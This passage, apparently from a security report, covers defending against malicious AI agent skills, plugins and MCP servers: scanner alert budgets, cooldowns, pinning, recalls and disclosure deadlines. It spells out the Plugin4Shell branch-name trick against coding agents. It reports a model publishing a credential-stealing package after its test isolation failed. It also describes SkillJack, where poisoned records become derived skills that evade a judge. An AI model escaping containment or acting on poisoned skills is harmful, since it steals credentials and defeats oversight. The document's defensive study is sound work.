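Skill-vetter, a skill that guides a coding agent through a review, had the best overall result when run with the small open model Qwen3.6. None of the registries in the study used it. The more expensive GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills but raised five times as many false alarms.

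The reasons for the misses suggest that detectors could be improved. In about three quarters of the misses by detectors with a language model, the detector had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it. The largest group of false alarms (36% of the findings examined) concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. For example, one detector blocked a telephone skill because it sent an access key to the company that had issued the key.

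More context can remove many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether each of 2,887 flagged skills fitted the GitHub project around it, and only 15 still looked suspicious. A project that looks consistent doesn't prove that a skill is safe, though, and the researchers describe their score as an aid for sorting alerts rather than as a verdict.

False-alarm rates also vary widely between tests of the same tool. When run with a language model, Cisco's scanner flagged 18% of the harmless skills in the study by Yang and colleagues, 37% in *MalSkillBench* and 67% in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026). The tests used different models and skills, so owners should try a scanner on their own components before relying on a published rate. A scanner with a very low false-alarm rate can also miss most malicious files. At one setting in *SkillGate* (2026), a scanner flagged under 1% of harmless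 skill files but caught only 18% of the malicious ones.

Scanners for unintended flaws vary just as much in accuracy. Kraishan checked samples of 42 alerts each by hand and found that 39 alerts about dependencies without a fixed version were correct, but only 7 about command injection were. An owner could let the dependency alerts block an installation automatically and have a second tool confirm the command injection alerts before anyone spends time on them.

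### An alert budget for 1,000 components

Suppose a company has 1,000 installed skills, one of them malicious, and uses skill-vetter with Qwen3.6. The first full scan costs about $1.20 in computing. It produces 63 false alarms and has a 93% chance of flagging the malicious skill. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, someone has to work for more than ten hours to find one malicious skill. With GPT-5.4, the scan would cost about $500 and produce 308 false alarms, or 51 hours of work.

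After the first scan, the number of alerts that return depends mainly on whether the company records its decisions. If it stores each dismissed alert with the skill's fingerprint, the alert returns only when the skill changes. The last row of the table assumes that 1.5% of the skills change each day, the rate Bharti measured for entries in the MCP registry.

| Policy | Scans a week | False alarms a week | Review time a week |
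|---|---|---|---|
| Scan everything daily, review every alert | 7,000 | 441 | 74 hours |
| Scan everything weekly, review every alert | 1,000 | 63 | 10.5 hours |
| Scan what has changed, remember dismissed alerts | 103 | 6 or 7 | About 1 hour |

Python packages would need more work because they change more often. If the company in the trial by Montaruli and colleagues had used 1,000 packages, it would have had, at the same rates, 74 new releases a day and 15 false alarms a week. At ten minutes per false alarm, reviewing them would take two and a half hours a week.

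If even this is too much, the company can require two different detectors to agree. In the npm comparison, GuardDog alone flagged about 25 of every 1,000 harmless packages. Requiring IntelGuard to agree reduced this to about 4, but also lowered the detection rate from 90% to 86%. Running the slower tool only on packages that the faster one has flagged gives the same result in less time.

Reviewers can also set the threshold to fit the time they have. Etteib and colleagues did this when they scanned about 134,000 skills from three registries. They reviewed 359 flagged skills, fewer than three per 1,000 scanned, and confirmed 131 as malicious and another 80 as offensive hacking tools. A threshold this strict keeps the work manageable, but nobody knows how many malicious skills fell below it.

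### A schedule by level of access

Review time is limited, so it should go first to the components that could do the most damage. The following schedule is a judgement based on the costs and detection rates above, and nobody seems to have tested one like it.

| What the component can reach | Before installation | When a fingerprint changes | Full re-check | While running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information only | One automatic scan | Automatic scan | Every three months | Keep logs |
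| Private files or messages | Two different scanners | Keep the old version until both scans pass | Monthly | Alert on new addresses |
| Passwords, payments, system commands or outgoing email | Two different scanners and a person's review | Keep the old version until a person approves the new one | Weekly | Block addresses that are not on an approved list |

Every component should be checked against new advisories daily, because this takes little effort. An agent can't keep using an old version of a remote server, so it should disconnect until the check is complete. The full re-check should include things that fingerprints miss, such as outside instructions, repository ownership and responses from remote tools. If it does, such a problem will go unnoticed for an average of 45 days in the first row, 15 in the second and 3.5 in the third, provided the check can detect it.

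None of this works without an inventory of the installed components. Each entry needs the following information:

- the component's name, source and exact version, and the machines it runs on
- fingerprints of its files and tool descriptions
- the addresses of remote servers and of any outside instructions
- its permissions, and the passwords and keys it can use
- the date of the last check, the scanner version and any dismissed alerts
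- the person who decides about alerts and updates

An inventory of installed components can start from settings files, but these are scattered across applications and may not name a version. The inventory therefore has to record which version the computer fetched, along with the packages inside each component.

The inventory will miss components that employees or agents install on their own. Regularly searching each machine for skill folders, plugins and running servers can find many of them, and the number found shows roughly how complete the inventory is. If the search finds 50 unlisted components and the inventory lists 950, at least 5% of the company's components were going unchecked.

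## Waiting before installing a new version

Malicious releases of popular packages often last only a few hours before someone notices and the registry removes them. A user who waits a few days before installing anything new never receives these releases. A rule called a cooldown automates this wait by blocking a new version until it has been public for a set time, often seven days. The cooldown does not inspect the new version, but it gives scanners, researchers and maintainers time to act before the user's computer downloads it.

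### How a package manager applies the rule

A package manager normally installs the newest published version of a package that meets the project's requirements. With a cooldown, it ignores any version uploaded too recently. Suppose version 2.3.0 of a package was uploaded on 1 June and version 2.3.1 on 18 June. Under a seven-day rule, someone who installs the package on 20 June gets 2.3.0. Version 2.3.1 becomes available to them on 25 June, unless the registry has removed it by then. Some tools apply the rule only to packages that a project names directly. Most packages depend on others, and these tools can still install new versions of those immediately.

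Package managers adopted cooldowns quickly (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). npm and PyPI already published each version's upload time, which helped because installers could filter out versions that were too new without any change to the registry.

| Package manager | Language | Cooldown available since |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, Yarn | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | October 2025 |
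| uv | Python | December 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 |
| pip | Python | April 2026 (fixed cut-off dates since January) |
| Bundler | Ruby | June 2026 |

These tools generally have no cooldown until a developer sets one, according to *RubyGems adds dependency cooldowns to counter supply chain attacks* (Cimpanu, 2026). Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, now waits about three days by default, according to a July 2026 announcement quoted in *dependency-cooldowns* (Willison, 2026).

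Cooldowns cover only some agent components. Many local MCP servers start through npx, which is part of npm, so npm's cooldown should apply to them, though owners should test this before relying on it. Users of a remote server don't install its updates, so they can't delay them. Nesbitt's survey lists no skill installer. Its closest entry to an agent client is VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which waits two hours before updating an extension automatically. Administrators can lengthen that delay, but it doesn't apply to new installations, manual updates or extensions from trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

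### How past attacks compare with the delay

In November 2025 William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a critical reply, quotes his findings that eight of the ten attacks had a window of less than a week to reach victims, and that waiting 14 days before installing new versions would have stopped all but one. The exception was a backdoor in the compression tool xz, which took five weeks to be discovered.

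Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if Woodruff had picked them at random, the true share with windows under a week could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Well-known attacks also tend to involve popular packages, where people notice problems quickly.

Several later attacks were over within hours. In March 2026 an attacker published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many language models. According to PyPI (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and quarantine came 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, and 40 to 50% of them fetched whatever version was newest. At that rate, between 100,000 and 130,000 installs would have fetched a malicious version in that time.

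A week later an attacker hijacked a maintainer's account for axios, a widely used JavaScript package for web requests. The attacker released versions that installed another package, plain-crypto-js, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Sources disagree about how long axios 1.14.1 was available after its release at 00:21 UTC. The maintainer said it was removed at 03:15, according to VPN Central's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives 03:25, and Endor Labs reports that it was available for about three and a half hours. In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, npm learned of the problem after 4 hours 12 minutes and removed the packages within another hour, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*.

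The table compares these releases with the earlier cases for which the start and end of the window are roughly known. The last three columns show how long each release would have stayed installable under a cooldown.

| Malicious release | Time available | One day | Seven days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, PyPI | 2 h 32 min | None | None | None |
| axios 1.14.1, npm | 2 h 54 min to 3 h 30 min | None | None | None |
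| plain-crypto-js 4.2.1, npm | About 3.5 hours | None | None | None |
| Nx, npm | 4 to 5 hours | None | None | None |
| paperclip-ai, PyPI | Up to 6 days | Up to 5 days | None | None |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16, npm | At most 8 days | Up to 7 days | Up to 1 day | None |
| browser-use-headless, PyPI | Up to 13 days | Up to 12 days | Up to 6 days | None |
| xz | About 5 weeks | Nearly 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

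A one-day cooldown would have covered the first four, with about 19 hours to spare even for Nx. Much shorter delays are risky. Cimpanu notes that the US agency CISA recommended waiting at least three hours. A three-hour wait would have covered LiteLLM but not Nx, and it would have covered axios only if the maintainer's removal time is right. VS Code's default of two hours would have covered none of them.

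The rows for paperclip-ai and browser-use-headless use the last recorded downloads because the removal dates are unknown. Researchers recognised both as malicious within two hours. Even when a malicious package is discovered quickly, a cooldown protects users only if the registry then removes the package or the installer refuses versions with a malware advisory. The advisory for browser-use-headless appeared less than 20 hours after the upload, so a one-day cooldown combined with an advisory check would have blocked it completely.

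Many companies would have to change their habits to benefit from waiting. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

### The age of a listing and the age of its contents

A waiting rule for skills has to specify whether the wait starts when the skill is listed or when its contents last changed. The Paperclip skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026, and Zenity Labs found that they were clean copies until the attacker altered them on 11 July. A seven-day wait counted from the listing date would have allowed installation from 12 July, a day after the change. Counting from the last change would have restarted the wait on 11 July.

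| Rule | Malicious skills installable | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No cooldown | 11 July to 2 August | 22 days |
| Listing at least 7 days old | 12 July to 2 August | 21 days |
| Contents at least 7 days old | 18 July to 2 August | 15 days |
| Contents at least 14 days old | 25 July to 2 August | 8 days |

The content rule is clearly better, but a week of waiting would still have left users exposed for two thirds of the attack, because almost nobody was checking the registry. Only a wait of more than three weeks would have outlasted the attack.

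The contents have to include every file the skill refers to. The malicious command was in a separate setup guide, so a rule that checked only the main skill files could have missed it.

The date also has to come from someone other than the developer, who can rewrite the dates that Git records. Even accurate dates can mislead. According to Nesbitt, Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, which are add-ons for automated builds, uses the commit date, so code committed 100 days ago but released only yesterday passes a seven-day rule. It is more reliable for the registry or the client to record when it first encountered a particular set of files, identified by their fingerprints.

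Package registries have a smaller version of the same problem, because a release can contain several files and its owner may add files later. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. An attacker who steals an account can therefore no longer add a malicious file to an old release that users already trust.

### Objections to waiting

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people with a cooldown rely on others to install new versions first and find the problems. This matters less where scanners examine every upload, because they can find problems without anyone being harmed first. One example is a package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published on PyPI during a security test after the test's isolation failed. According to Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, the package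 stole credentials and was available for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, before PyPI's defences removed it.

Paterson's objection is stronger for skills, since the Paperclip skills went unnoticed for three weeks while trending. Scanners can also miss what a user notices by accident. The xz backdoor was found because a system was running more slowly than expected.

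Paterson would prefer an upload queue at the registry, which would delay a release for everyone. The community-run Ruby server gem.coop makes the delay optional, and users who connect through its cooldown address see new releases only after 48 hours. Debian, a Linux distribution, similarly keeps new versions of the software it packages in its "unstable" collection for 2 to 10 days before moving them to "testing".

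An attacker could outwait the delay, and Datadog Security Labs expects some to do so by keeping their code inactive until it ends. insanitybit argues that Woodruff's figures reflect attackers who expect victims to update immediately, so nobody knows how well cooldowns would work if they were common.

An attacker who waits out the cooldown risks being caught, however, because the code is open to inspection the whole time, and someone using a stolen account has to keep the real owner from noticing. The axios attacker was already using the maintainer's account to delete users' reports during the three-hour attack, and doing so for a week would be harder. But this risk largely disappears when a skill fetches its instructions from a website, because the attacker can keep the page harmless until the cooldown ends.

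Cooldowns delay urgent fixes too. In *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, alexsavio points out that a company cannot follow both a cooldown and a rule to install security fixes immediately, and that the conflict recurs whenever a flaw becomes public during the wait. Several tools therefore have exceptions. Dependabot ignores the cooldown for security updates, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the version in use has an advisory.

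The exception may often be unnecessary on npm. In the data from Robinson and colleagues, the median fix came out 19 days before the flaw appeared in a vulnerability database, so a seven-day wait would have ended 12 days before the listing. The exception is most useful when a fix comes out on the day of disclosure or later, because attackers can start exploiting a newly published flaw within days.

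Exceptions also give attackers a way around the cooldown. insanitybit describes an attacker who publishes a malicious version and then reports a vulnerability in the previous one, so that users hurry to upgrade. It would be safer to exempt only the version that an advisory names as the fix, and to have a person review the changes before installing it.

Cooldowns do very little against unintended flaws. The median time before a fix on npm is about 59 months, so a user who waits a week usually gets the same flaw a week later.

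### Pinning a reviewed version

After a cooldown ends, the client may still install the new version automatically, even if no one has reviewed it. Pinning prevents this by having the owner specify one reviewed version, which the client uses until someone approves another. In the LiteLLM attack, the 50 to 60% of installs that didn't fetch the newest version by default were safe if they requested an earlier one. Pinning also stops fixes from arriving automatically, so someone has to follow the component's advisories and approve new versions.

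The pin should identify the contents, not just a name. In Git, a repository's owner can move a tag such as "v2" to different code, whereas a commit hash is a 40-character fingerprint of one exact snapshot. Many components have no such pin. According to Red Hat (2026), plug-in updates in Claude Code have neither a pinned version nor a content hash.

A pin also works only if the client checks that the code it received is the code the pin identifies. The client should repeat this check before each use, in case the files on disk have changed. samy-blog proposes a specification for this called Seal. Under Seal, the agent compares every file in a plugin with fingerprints stored at review, and warns the user or blocks the plugin if anything differs.

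In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four major coding agents had left out the basic check. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit of a plugin but never verified what they had received. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains the trick that worked on the first three. Git allows a branch to have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, and when a branch and a commit share a name, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore do the following:

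1. create a branch named after the pinned hash
2. put malicious code on that branch and make it the repository's default
3. wait for an agent to install the plugin, run the malicious code and report that it had installed the pinned version

A different weakness in Gemini CLI, involving a default branch named FETCH_HEAD, had the same result. Where Claude Code or Codex updated plugins automatically, an attacker could also replace a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user.

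The fix takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks which commit it has and stops if this differs from the pin. Marketplaces could solve only part of the problem, by accepting only plugins from hosts that forbid branch names resembling hashes, which in practice means GitHub. This would not have helped users of Gemini CLI. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, reported the flaw to the vendors in June, about three months before publishing it. Claude Code has had the fix since version 2.1.179, and Codex since version 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

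## Recalling a component that is already installed

When Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills, people who had already installed them kept their copies. Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might also remain in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* noted that users still had to remove the skills by hand.

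A recall disables, replaces or removes the copies of a component that are still installed after a takedown. It is harder than a takedown because a registry controls its own listings, but the copies are on other people's machines, and many of their owners don't know that anything is wrong.

### The steps and who can take them

In the table below, the client is the application that runs the agent, such as Claude Code.

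| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop new installs | The registry or the publisher; an employer for its own staff |
| 2. Publish a notice that programs can read | The registry, the publisher or a vulnerability database |
| 3. Find out who has the component | The client maker, if the client reports what it loads; an employer or user for their own machines |
| 4. Disable it on each machine | The client maker, the employer or the user |
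| 5. Revoke the credentials it could reach | The user or employer, through the service that issued them |
| 6. Undo what it left behind | The user or employer |
| 7. Confirm that every copy is gone | The client maker or employer, if machines report back |

A malicious remote server has no installed copies to remove. Its users have to disconnect from it and revoke the access they gave it, and an employer can block its address.

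The early steps of a recall can take hours even when developers react quickly. In May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, a code-editor extension for the Nx build tool. Hsu (2026) gives the times in *Postmortem*.

| 18 May 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | The attacker uploads version 18.95.0 to the Visual Studio Marketplace |
| 12:33 | The same version goes live on a second registry, Open VSX |
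| 12:36 | A maintainer gets a routine email about an upload that they were not expecting |
| 12:47 | The maintainer removes it from the Visual Studio Marketplace |
| 13:09 | Open VSX removes it |
| 17:01 | The developers publish an advisory and start contacting users |

Open VSX sends no email about uploads, and the maintainer thought to check it only after dealing with the first registry. A recall should therefore start with a list of every registry that carries the component. People who already had the extension got no public warning until more than four hours after the first removal. OSV (2026) published its entry on 1 June, so a program that relied on that database would have missed the problem for two weeks.

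### Stopping new installs and giving notice

PyPI's administrators can quarantine a project they suspect is malicious, which removes it from the index that installers read, and can release it later if the alarm was false (PyPI, 2024). Since August 2025, PyPI has also published a machine-readable "quarantined" status that installers and mirrors can use to inform users (PyPI, 2025). But an installer can warn users only when they run it, so the owner of a server that has been running for a month would not see the warning.

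npm removes malicious versions and publishes advisories. Its audit command compares these with the packages in a project's lockfile, so it cannot check the many local MCP servers that have none.

An entry in the official MCP registry points to code stored elsewhere, often on npm. The registry's operators remove a server by changing its status to "deleted", which does not remove the package from npm. Many users find servers through other sites that copy the registry's list. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, these sites should read the list regularly, for example hourly, but can choose whether to drop deleted servers.

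The MCP Registry moderation policy covers malware but not unintended flaws, so a server with a known vulnerability can keep its "active" status. Deleted entries usually stay readable, so an owner's software can still look up every installed server during a recall. A design note in a copy of the registry's code on GitCode describes a short free-text message that can accompany a status. There is no separate field for a replacement server, so a client could display the message but could not use it to switch to a safe server automatically.

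ClawHub and skills.sh have removed malicious skills after reports, but neither seems to publish a notice that a client could check against the skills installed on a machine.

Finding the owners of installed copies gets harder with time. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials. It had been available since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads when researchers discovered it in November 2024. The download count doesn't identify the owners, and few organisations are likely to keep installation logs for nearly four years. An employer with an up-to-date inventory can at least find the copies on its own machines quickly.

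### Disabling installed copies

Microsoft can remotely uninstall malicious Visual Studio Code extensions, but most agent components have no such recall mechanism. If someone reports a malicious extension and Microsoft confirms it, the company removes the extension from its marketplace and adds it to a block list. The editor then uninstalls existing copies automatically, according to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*. The same happens if an extension depends on something with a vulnerability. Browser makers such as Google and Mozilla can also disable installed extensions.

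PyPI, npm and the official MCP registry cannot disable an installed copy, and there is no sign that ClawHub or skills.sh can.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of connecting a model to outside services, were easier to control centrally. Li and colleagues note that no plugin code ran on the user's machine, and that OpenAI shut the whole system down on 9 April 2024. Skills run in several dozen products from different companies, and each company could disable only the copies that its own product loads.

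Employers have more control over their own staff's machines. The table summarises what Anthropic and GitHub offer administrators.

| Product | What an administrator can do | When the change arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Restrict which marketplaces staff can add; install plugins that users cannot turn off | At the next start or an hourly check |
| Skills and plugins synced from a Claude account | Turn off Skills for the organisation, which removes synced copies from Claude Code | Syncing runs when a terminal session starts |
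| GitHub Copilot | Restrict marketplaces; disable named plugins | When the user signs in with a supported version |

PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* lists a similar centrally enforced settings file for OpenAI's Codex.

Some of these controls prevent installation but don't remove what is already installed. The marketplace restriction that GitHub (2026) introduced as a preview in June limits where users can install plugins from. The administrator should also disable by name any unwanted plugin that staff already have. Turning off Skills for a whole organisation removes all copies, including harmless ones.

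Users who remove a plugin can easily leave part of it behind. According to Anthropic, removing a marketplace from Claude Code uninstalls every plugin that came from it. But when a user uninstalls a single plugin, any other plugins that were installed automatically with it remain, along with any malicious code in them, until the user runs a separate clean-up command.

A plugin may also be part of a project's shared settings. When a user uninstalls such a plugin, Claude Code prompts the user to choose between disabling it for themselves and removing it for everyone. Disabling it for one user leaves it enabled for colleagues. Open sessions may need a reload before a change takes effect, so a recall notice should include an instruction to restart.

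Automatic updates can replace a flawed or malicious component if the developer publishes a clean version under the same name. Claude Code leaves these updates off by default for plugins from third-party marketplaces, so users would have to install the clean version themselves.

### What can remain after removal

Some early malicious skills on ClawHub posed as automatic updaters. Unit 42 reports that these skills set up scheduled jobs, which kept the attacker's connection open after the user removed the skill. *MalSkillBench* lists other places where malicious skills can hide a way to regain access, including the settings file that the command line reads at startup and the list of services that Linux starts automatically.

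The malicious Nx Console installed a Python backdoor, and on macOS it added an entry that restarted the backdoor after a reboot. On Linux it tried to change the file that controls administrator rights. Uninstalling the extension would not have reversed any of this. Hsu advises affected users to consider rebuilding the whole machine.

Malicious skills can also alter the agent's memory and configuration files. The owner can compare these files with a backup from before the installation and look for new instructions, tool servers or permissions. Without such a backup, starting again with clean files is safer than trying to recognise every harmful sentence.

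#### Stolen credentials

An attacker can keep using credentials long after the component that stole them is gone. The attack on Nx Console began on 11 May, when a contributor working on an unrelated project installed a malicious version of a package from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The package stole the contributor's GitHub token, and the attacker was using it within 74 seconds.

An advisory made TanStack's problem public shortly after midnight on 12 May. The Nx developers checked their own repositories, found nothing and didn't realise that a contributor's machine was affected. The attacker used the token again on 15 and 16 May, and published the malicious extension under the contributor's name on 18 May, six and a half days after the advisory. Revoking the token on 12 May would probably have prevented this, but removing the TanStack package would not have.

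It can be hard to tell whether a component had time to steal anything. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the Paperclip malware ran on it, and replacing all accessible credentials if the owner cannot rule that out. Files on the machine may not settle the question, because the malware deleted its downloaded program after use. Network logs are better evidence, because the malware fetched the program with one request and delivered the stolen data with another. However, both requests went to the same server and differed only in the path, which many logs don't record for encrypted traffic. A company with such logs could see that a machine had contacted the attacker but not whether it had sent any credentials, so it should replace them.

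An owner should revoke old credentials immediately, from a different machine, and put new ones on the affected machine only after cleaning or rebuilding it. Otherwise a surviving backdoor can steal the new credentials too.

#### Skills that an agent wrote itself

Some agents turn records of their past work into new skills. If a malicious component influenced that work, its effects could survive in a skill that isn't listed on any registry and has no publisher. *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether deleting a harmful record also ends the harm from skills derived from it.

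The researchers wrote 65 records of tasks in which a harmful action looked routine, such as sending data to an outsider as a "backup". A system called SkillX turned them into 264 skills and stored these separately from the records. The researchers then ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions and counted how often each one triggered the harmful behaviour.

| Condition | Tasks triggered | Share of 25 |
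|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the harmful record directly | 17 | 68% |
| The agent uses the derived skills; the records still exist | 10 | 40% |
| The agent uses the derived skills; the records are gone | 8 | 32% |

The paper reports that 80% of the triggers through derived skills, or eight of ten, survived deletion. With only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The drop from ten to eight is weak evidence that deletion helped at all, because deleting the records did not change the stored skills. The model may just have chosen different skills on different runs.

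The test used one language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the agent carried out no harmful action. A task counted as triggered if the agent selected a skill that a pattern search and the model flagged as breaking the rules. The researchers planted the records themselves. A malicious skill that an agent had used for weeks might leave similar records, but the experiment did not test this.

Scanning may miss such leftovers. When the model acted as a judge, it flagged 98.5% of the original records but only 11.4% of the skills derived from them. Friendly names and descriptions seem to be part of the reason. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge flagged 10% when it saw everything and 37% when it saw only the content. Ying and colleagues recommend that agents store a link from each derived skill to its source records, so that anyone who deletes a record can find the skills that came from it.

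### Arguments for and against a remote switch

The main argument for remote disabling is speed. If Claude Code clients make their hourly checks for new settings at random times, half of those running will have an administrator's changes within 30 minutes and the rest within an hour. A recall that depends on users reading an advisory may take weeks, and some users will never see it.

The most obvious danger of a recall is disabling something harmless. Toda and Mori's detector, CHASE, has a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, or 2 of 2,500 harmless packages, but at that rate a scan of PyPI's nearly 640,000 packages would wrongly flag about 500. *MalSkillBench* tested security tools designed for other purposes on 4,000 harmless skills, and one flagged 3,979 of them.

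Human review prevents many of these mistakes. Microsoft (2025) reported in June that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code since January and removed 110. Acting on suspicion alone would have removed the other 26 too, nearly a fifth of the total. But review takes time. The Visual Studio Marketplace promises an initial response to a report within one business day, while the malicious Nx Console was available for less than an hour.

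Disabling a component can also interrupt legitimate work, since an agent that loses a tool halfway through a task may leave files or payments in an inconsistent state. Stopping malware usually justifies that risk. For an unintended flaw that nobody has exploited, the interruption may do more harm than the flaw, and a warning with a deadline for updating seems more proportionate.

A remote switch also gives its holder power over other people's software. A company could use it against a competitor, a government could order the company to use it, or an attacker might take it over. In the MCP registry, anyone with permission to publish a server can also change its status, according to the design note on GitCode. If clients automatically disabled every server marked "deleted", a stolen publisher account might be enough to switch off an honest server for all its users.

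A switch that can install software is even more dangerous. Administrators of Claude Code can require a marketplace on every machine and install plugins that users cannot remove. An employer can use this control to replace a bad plugin within an hour, but an attacker with the administrator's account could use it to distribute one just as quickly.

Several existing practices could limit these risks. PyPI's quarantine is reversible, so an operator can act on strong suspicion and correct a mistake later. The MCP registry accepts public appeals. After the attack, the Nx developers began requiring approval from two administrators before each release, and a client maker could require the same before disabling a component. A public switch would probably be safest if it could only disable components, published a reason each time and let the owner of a machine override it. However, a malicious component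 with full access to the machine could also use the override.

### Measuring how complete a recall is

A completion curve shows what share of the installed copies a recall has dealt with over time. If N copies existed when the recall began and A(t) are still active after time t, then

C(t) = 1 − A(t)/N.

The half-life is the time until half of the installed copies are gone. If every remaining copy has the same chance of removal each day, the share still active halves with each further half-life. With a half-life of three days, the average copy lasts 4.3 days, and removing 99% of copies takes about 20 days.

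Real recalls are likely to slow down over time, because the copies that are easiest to remove go first. In a hypothetical example, a company finds a malicious plugin on 200 machines and tracks three parts of the recall.

| Time since the recall began | Plugin disabled | Credentials replaced | Machine checked or rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 day | 180 | 60 | 15 |
| 7 days | 190 | 150 | 100 |
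| 30 days | 194 | 188 | 176 |

The half-life is under an hour for disabling the plugin but seven days for checking machines. Reporting only the first figure would make the recall look almost finished while most of the stolen credentials still worked.

The last six machines have not contacted the company since the recall began. Leaving them out would give a completion rate of 194 out of 194, but the plugin may still be running on them, so they should stay in the total as censored cases. Although there are only six, they could account for 180 install-days, compared with at most about 6 for the 150 copies disabled within the first hour.

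Calculating such a curve requires the following data:

- the number of copies at the start, identified by the fingerprint of what the client loaded
- the last time each machine reported
- confirmation from each client that it no longer loads the component
- any later reinstallation, for example from a cache or another project
- the state of the credentials and leftover files on each machine

Nobody can work out what share of a component's copies has been removed without knowing how many were installed, and for public components there is often no reliable count. Microsoft counted 28 installs of the malicious Nx Console, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. The extension's own usage data showed about 6,000 activations, more than 200 times Microsoft's figure. Part of the gap arises because one machine can activate an extension many times. Hsu adds that Microsoft's count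 may leave out updates, and most existing users would have received the malicious version through automatic updates.

Client makers could supply that number, but they would need to know which components people use, and that can reveal a good deal about users' work. It would be more private for each client to download the block list, compare it with its own components, and report only that it had found and disabled a listed component, without identifying the user. The total of these reports would show how many copies the recall had reached, but it would miss machines that are offline or run a client without the feature.

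## Disclosure deadlines and who must be told

A recall can't begin until someone who can act on the problem learns of it. Whoever finds the problem has to decide whom to tell first and when to tell everyone else. Both choices depend on whether the component is flawed or malicious.

### Different rules for flaws and malice

Publishing an unintended flaw before a fix exists may help attackers, so the maintainer needs a private report and some time. Secrecy is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw and the maintainer is working on it. This suggests a norm of telling the maintainer at once and the public when a fix is out or a set deadline passes. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, there is much less reason to wait, so several organisations then cut the deadline to seven days.

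Someone who finds a malicious component should tell the registry immediately and the public as soon as they confirm it is malicious. The component's author already knows what it does, so delaying disclosure keeps no information from the attacker, and each extra day leads to more installations and more stolen data.

A short delay can still be justified. The finder needs time to check the evidence before accusing a developer who may be honest. The registry may need a few hours to remove the files before an announcement draws curious people to them. Investigators may want to find related components before the attacker deletes them. These tasks usually take hours or days, and anyone who asks for a longer delay should explain which task requires it.

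A hijacked component is harder to handle. Its real owner is a victim who can help, but the attacker may control the owner's account, as in the axios attack, where the attacker deleted users' reports. The finder should contact the owner some other way and report to the registry at the same time.

npm lists four steps for handling malware: confirm the report, remove the package, publish a placeholder in its place and publish an advisory. GitHub, which owns npm, tells package owners that it tries to contact them privately about reported malware and discloses the problem if they don't act in time. This is sensible when a package has been hijacked, but if the owner is the attacker, it warns them that the malware has been reported.

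### Coordinated disclosure step by step

The usual procedure for an unintended flaw is called coordinated disclosure. Its details vary, but the main steps are:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and works out which versions it affects.
2. The finder sends the maintainer a private report, which normally starts the deadline.
3. The maintainer confirms the flaw, and an authorised organisation reserves a CVE identifier for it.
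4. The maintainer writes and tests a fix.
5. Other organisations that must adapt or distribute the fix may get advance notice.
6. The maintainer releases the fix with an advisory.
7. The finder publishes the technical details.

A useful report reduces the maintainer's work. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes reports that include the likely impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps or code to reproduce the flaw. Under the policy, a security engineer reviews every finding from an automated system before OpenAI sends it.

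The table shows the deadlines as of early December 2026, with the changes already announced.

| Organisation | When it publishes an unfixed flaw | If attackers are exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days after the report; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | Earlier, case by case |
| Anthropic, reports sent in 2026 | 90 days | 7 days |
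| Anthropic, reports sent from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest | 7 days |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | May publish without consent |

CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software makers. In an old post on its archived blog, npm described a 45-day embargo for flaws reported to it privately. If a flaw was already public elsewhere, npm gave the maintainer 48 hours to respond before adding the flaw to its own database.

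#### Project Zero

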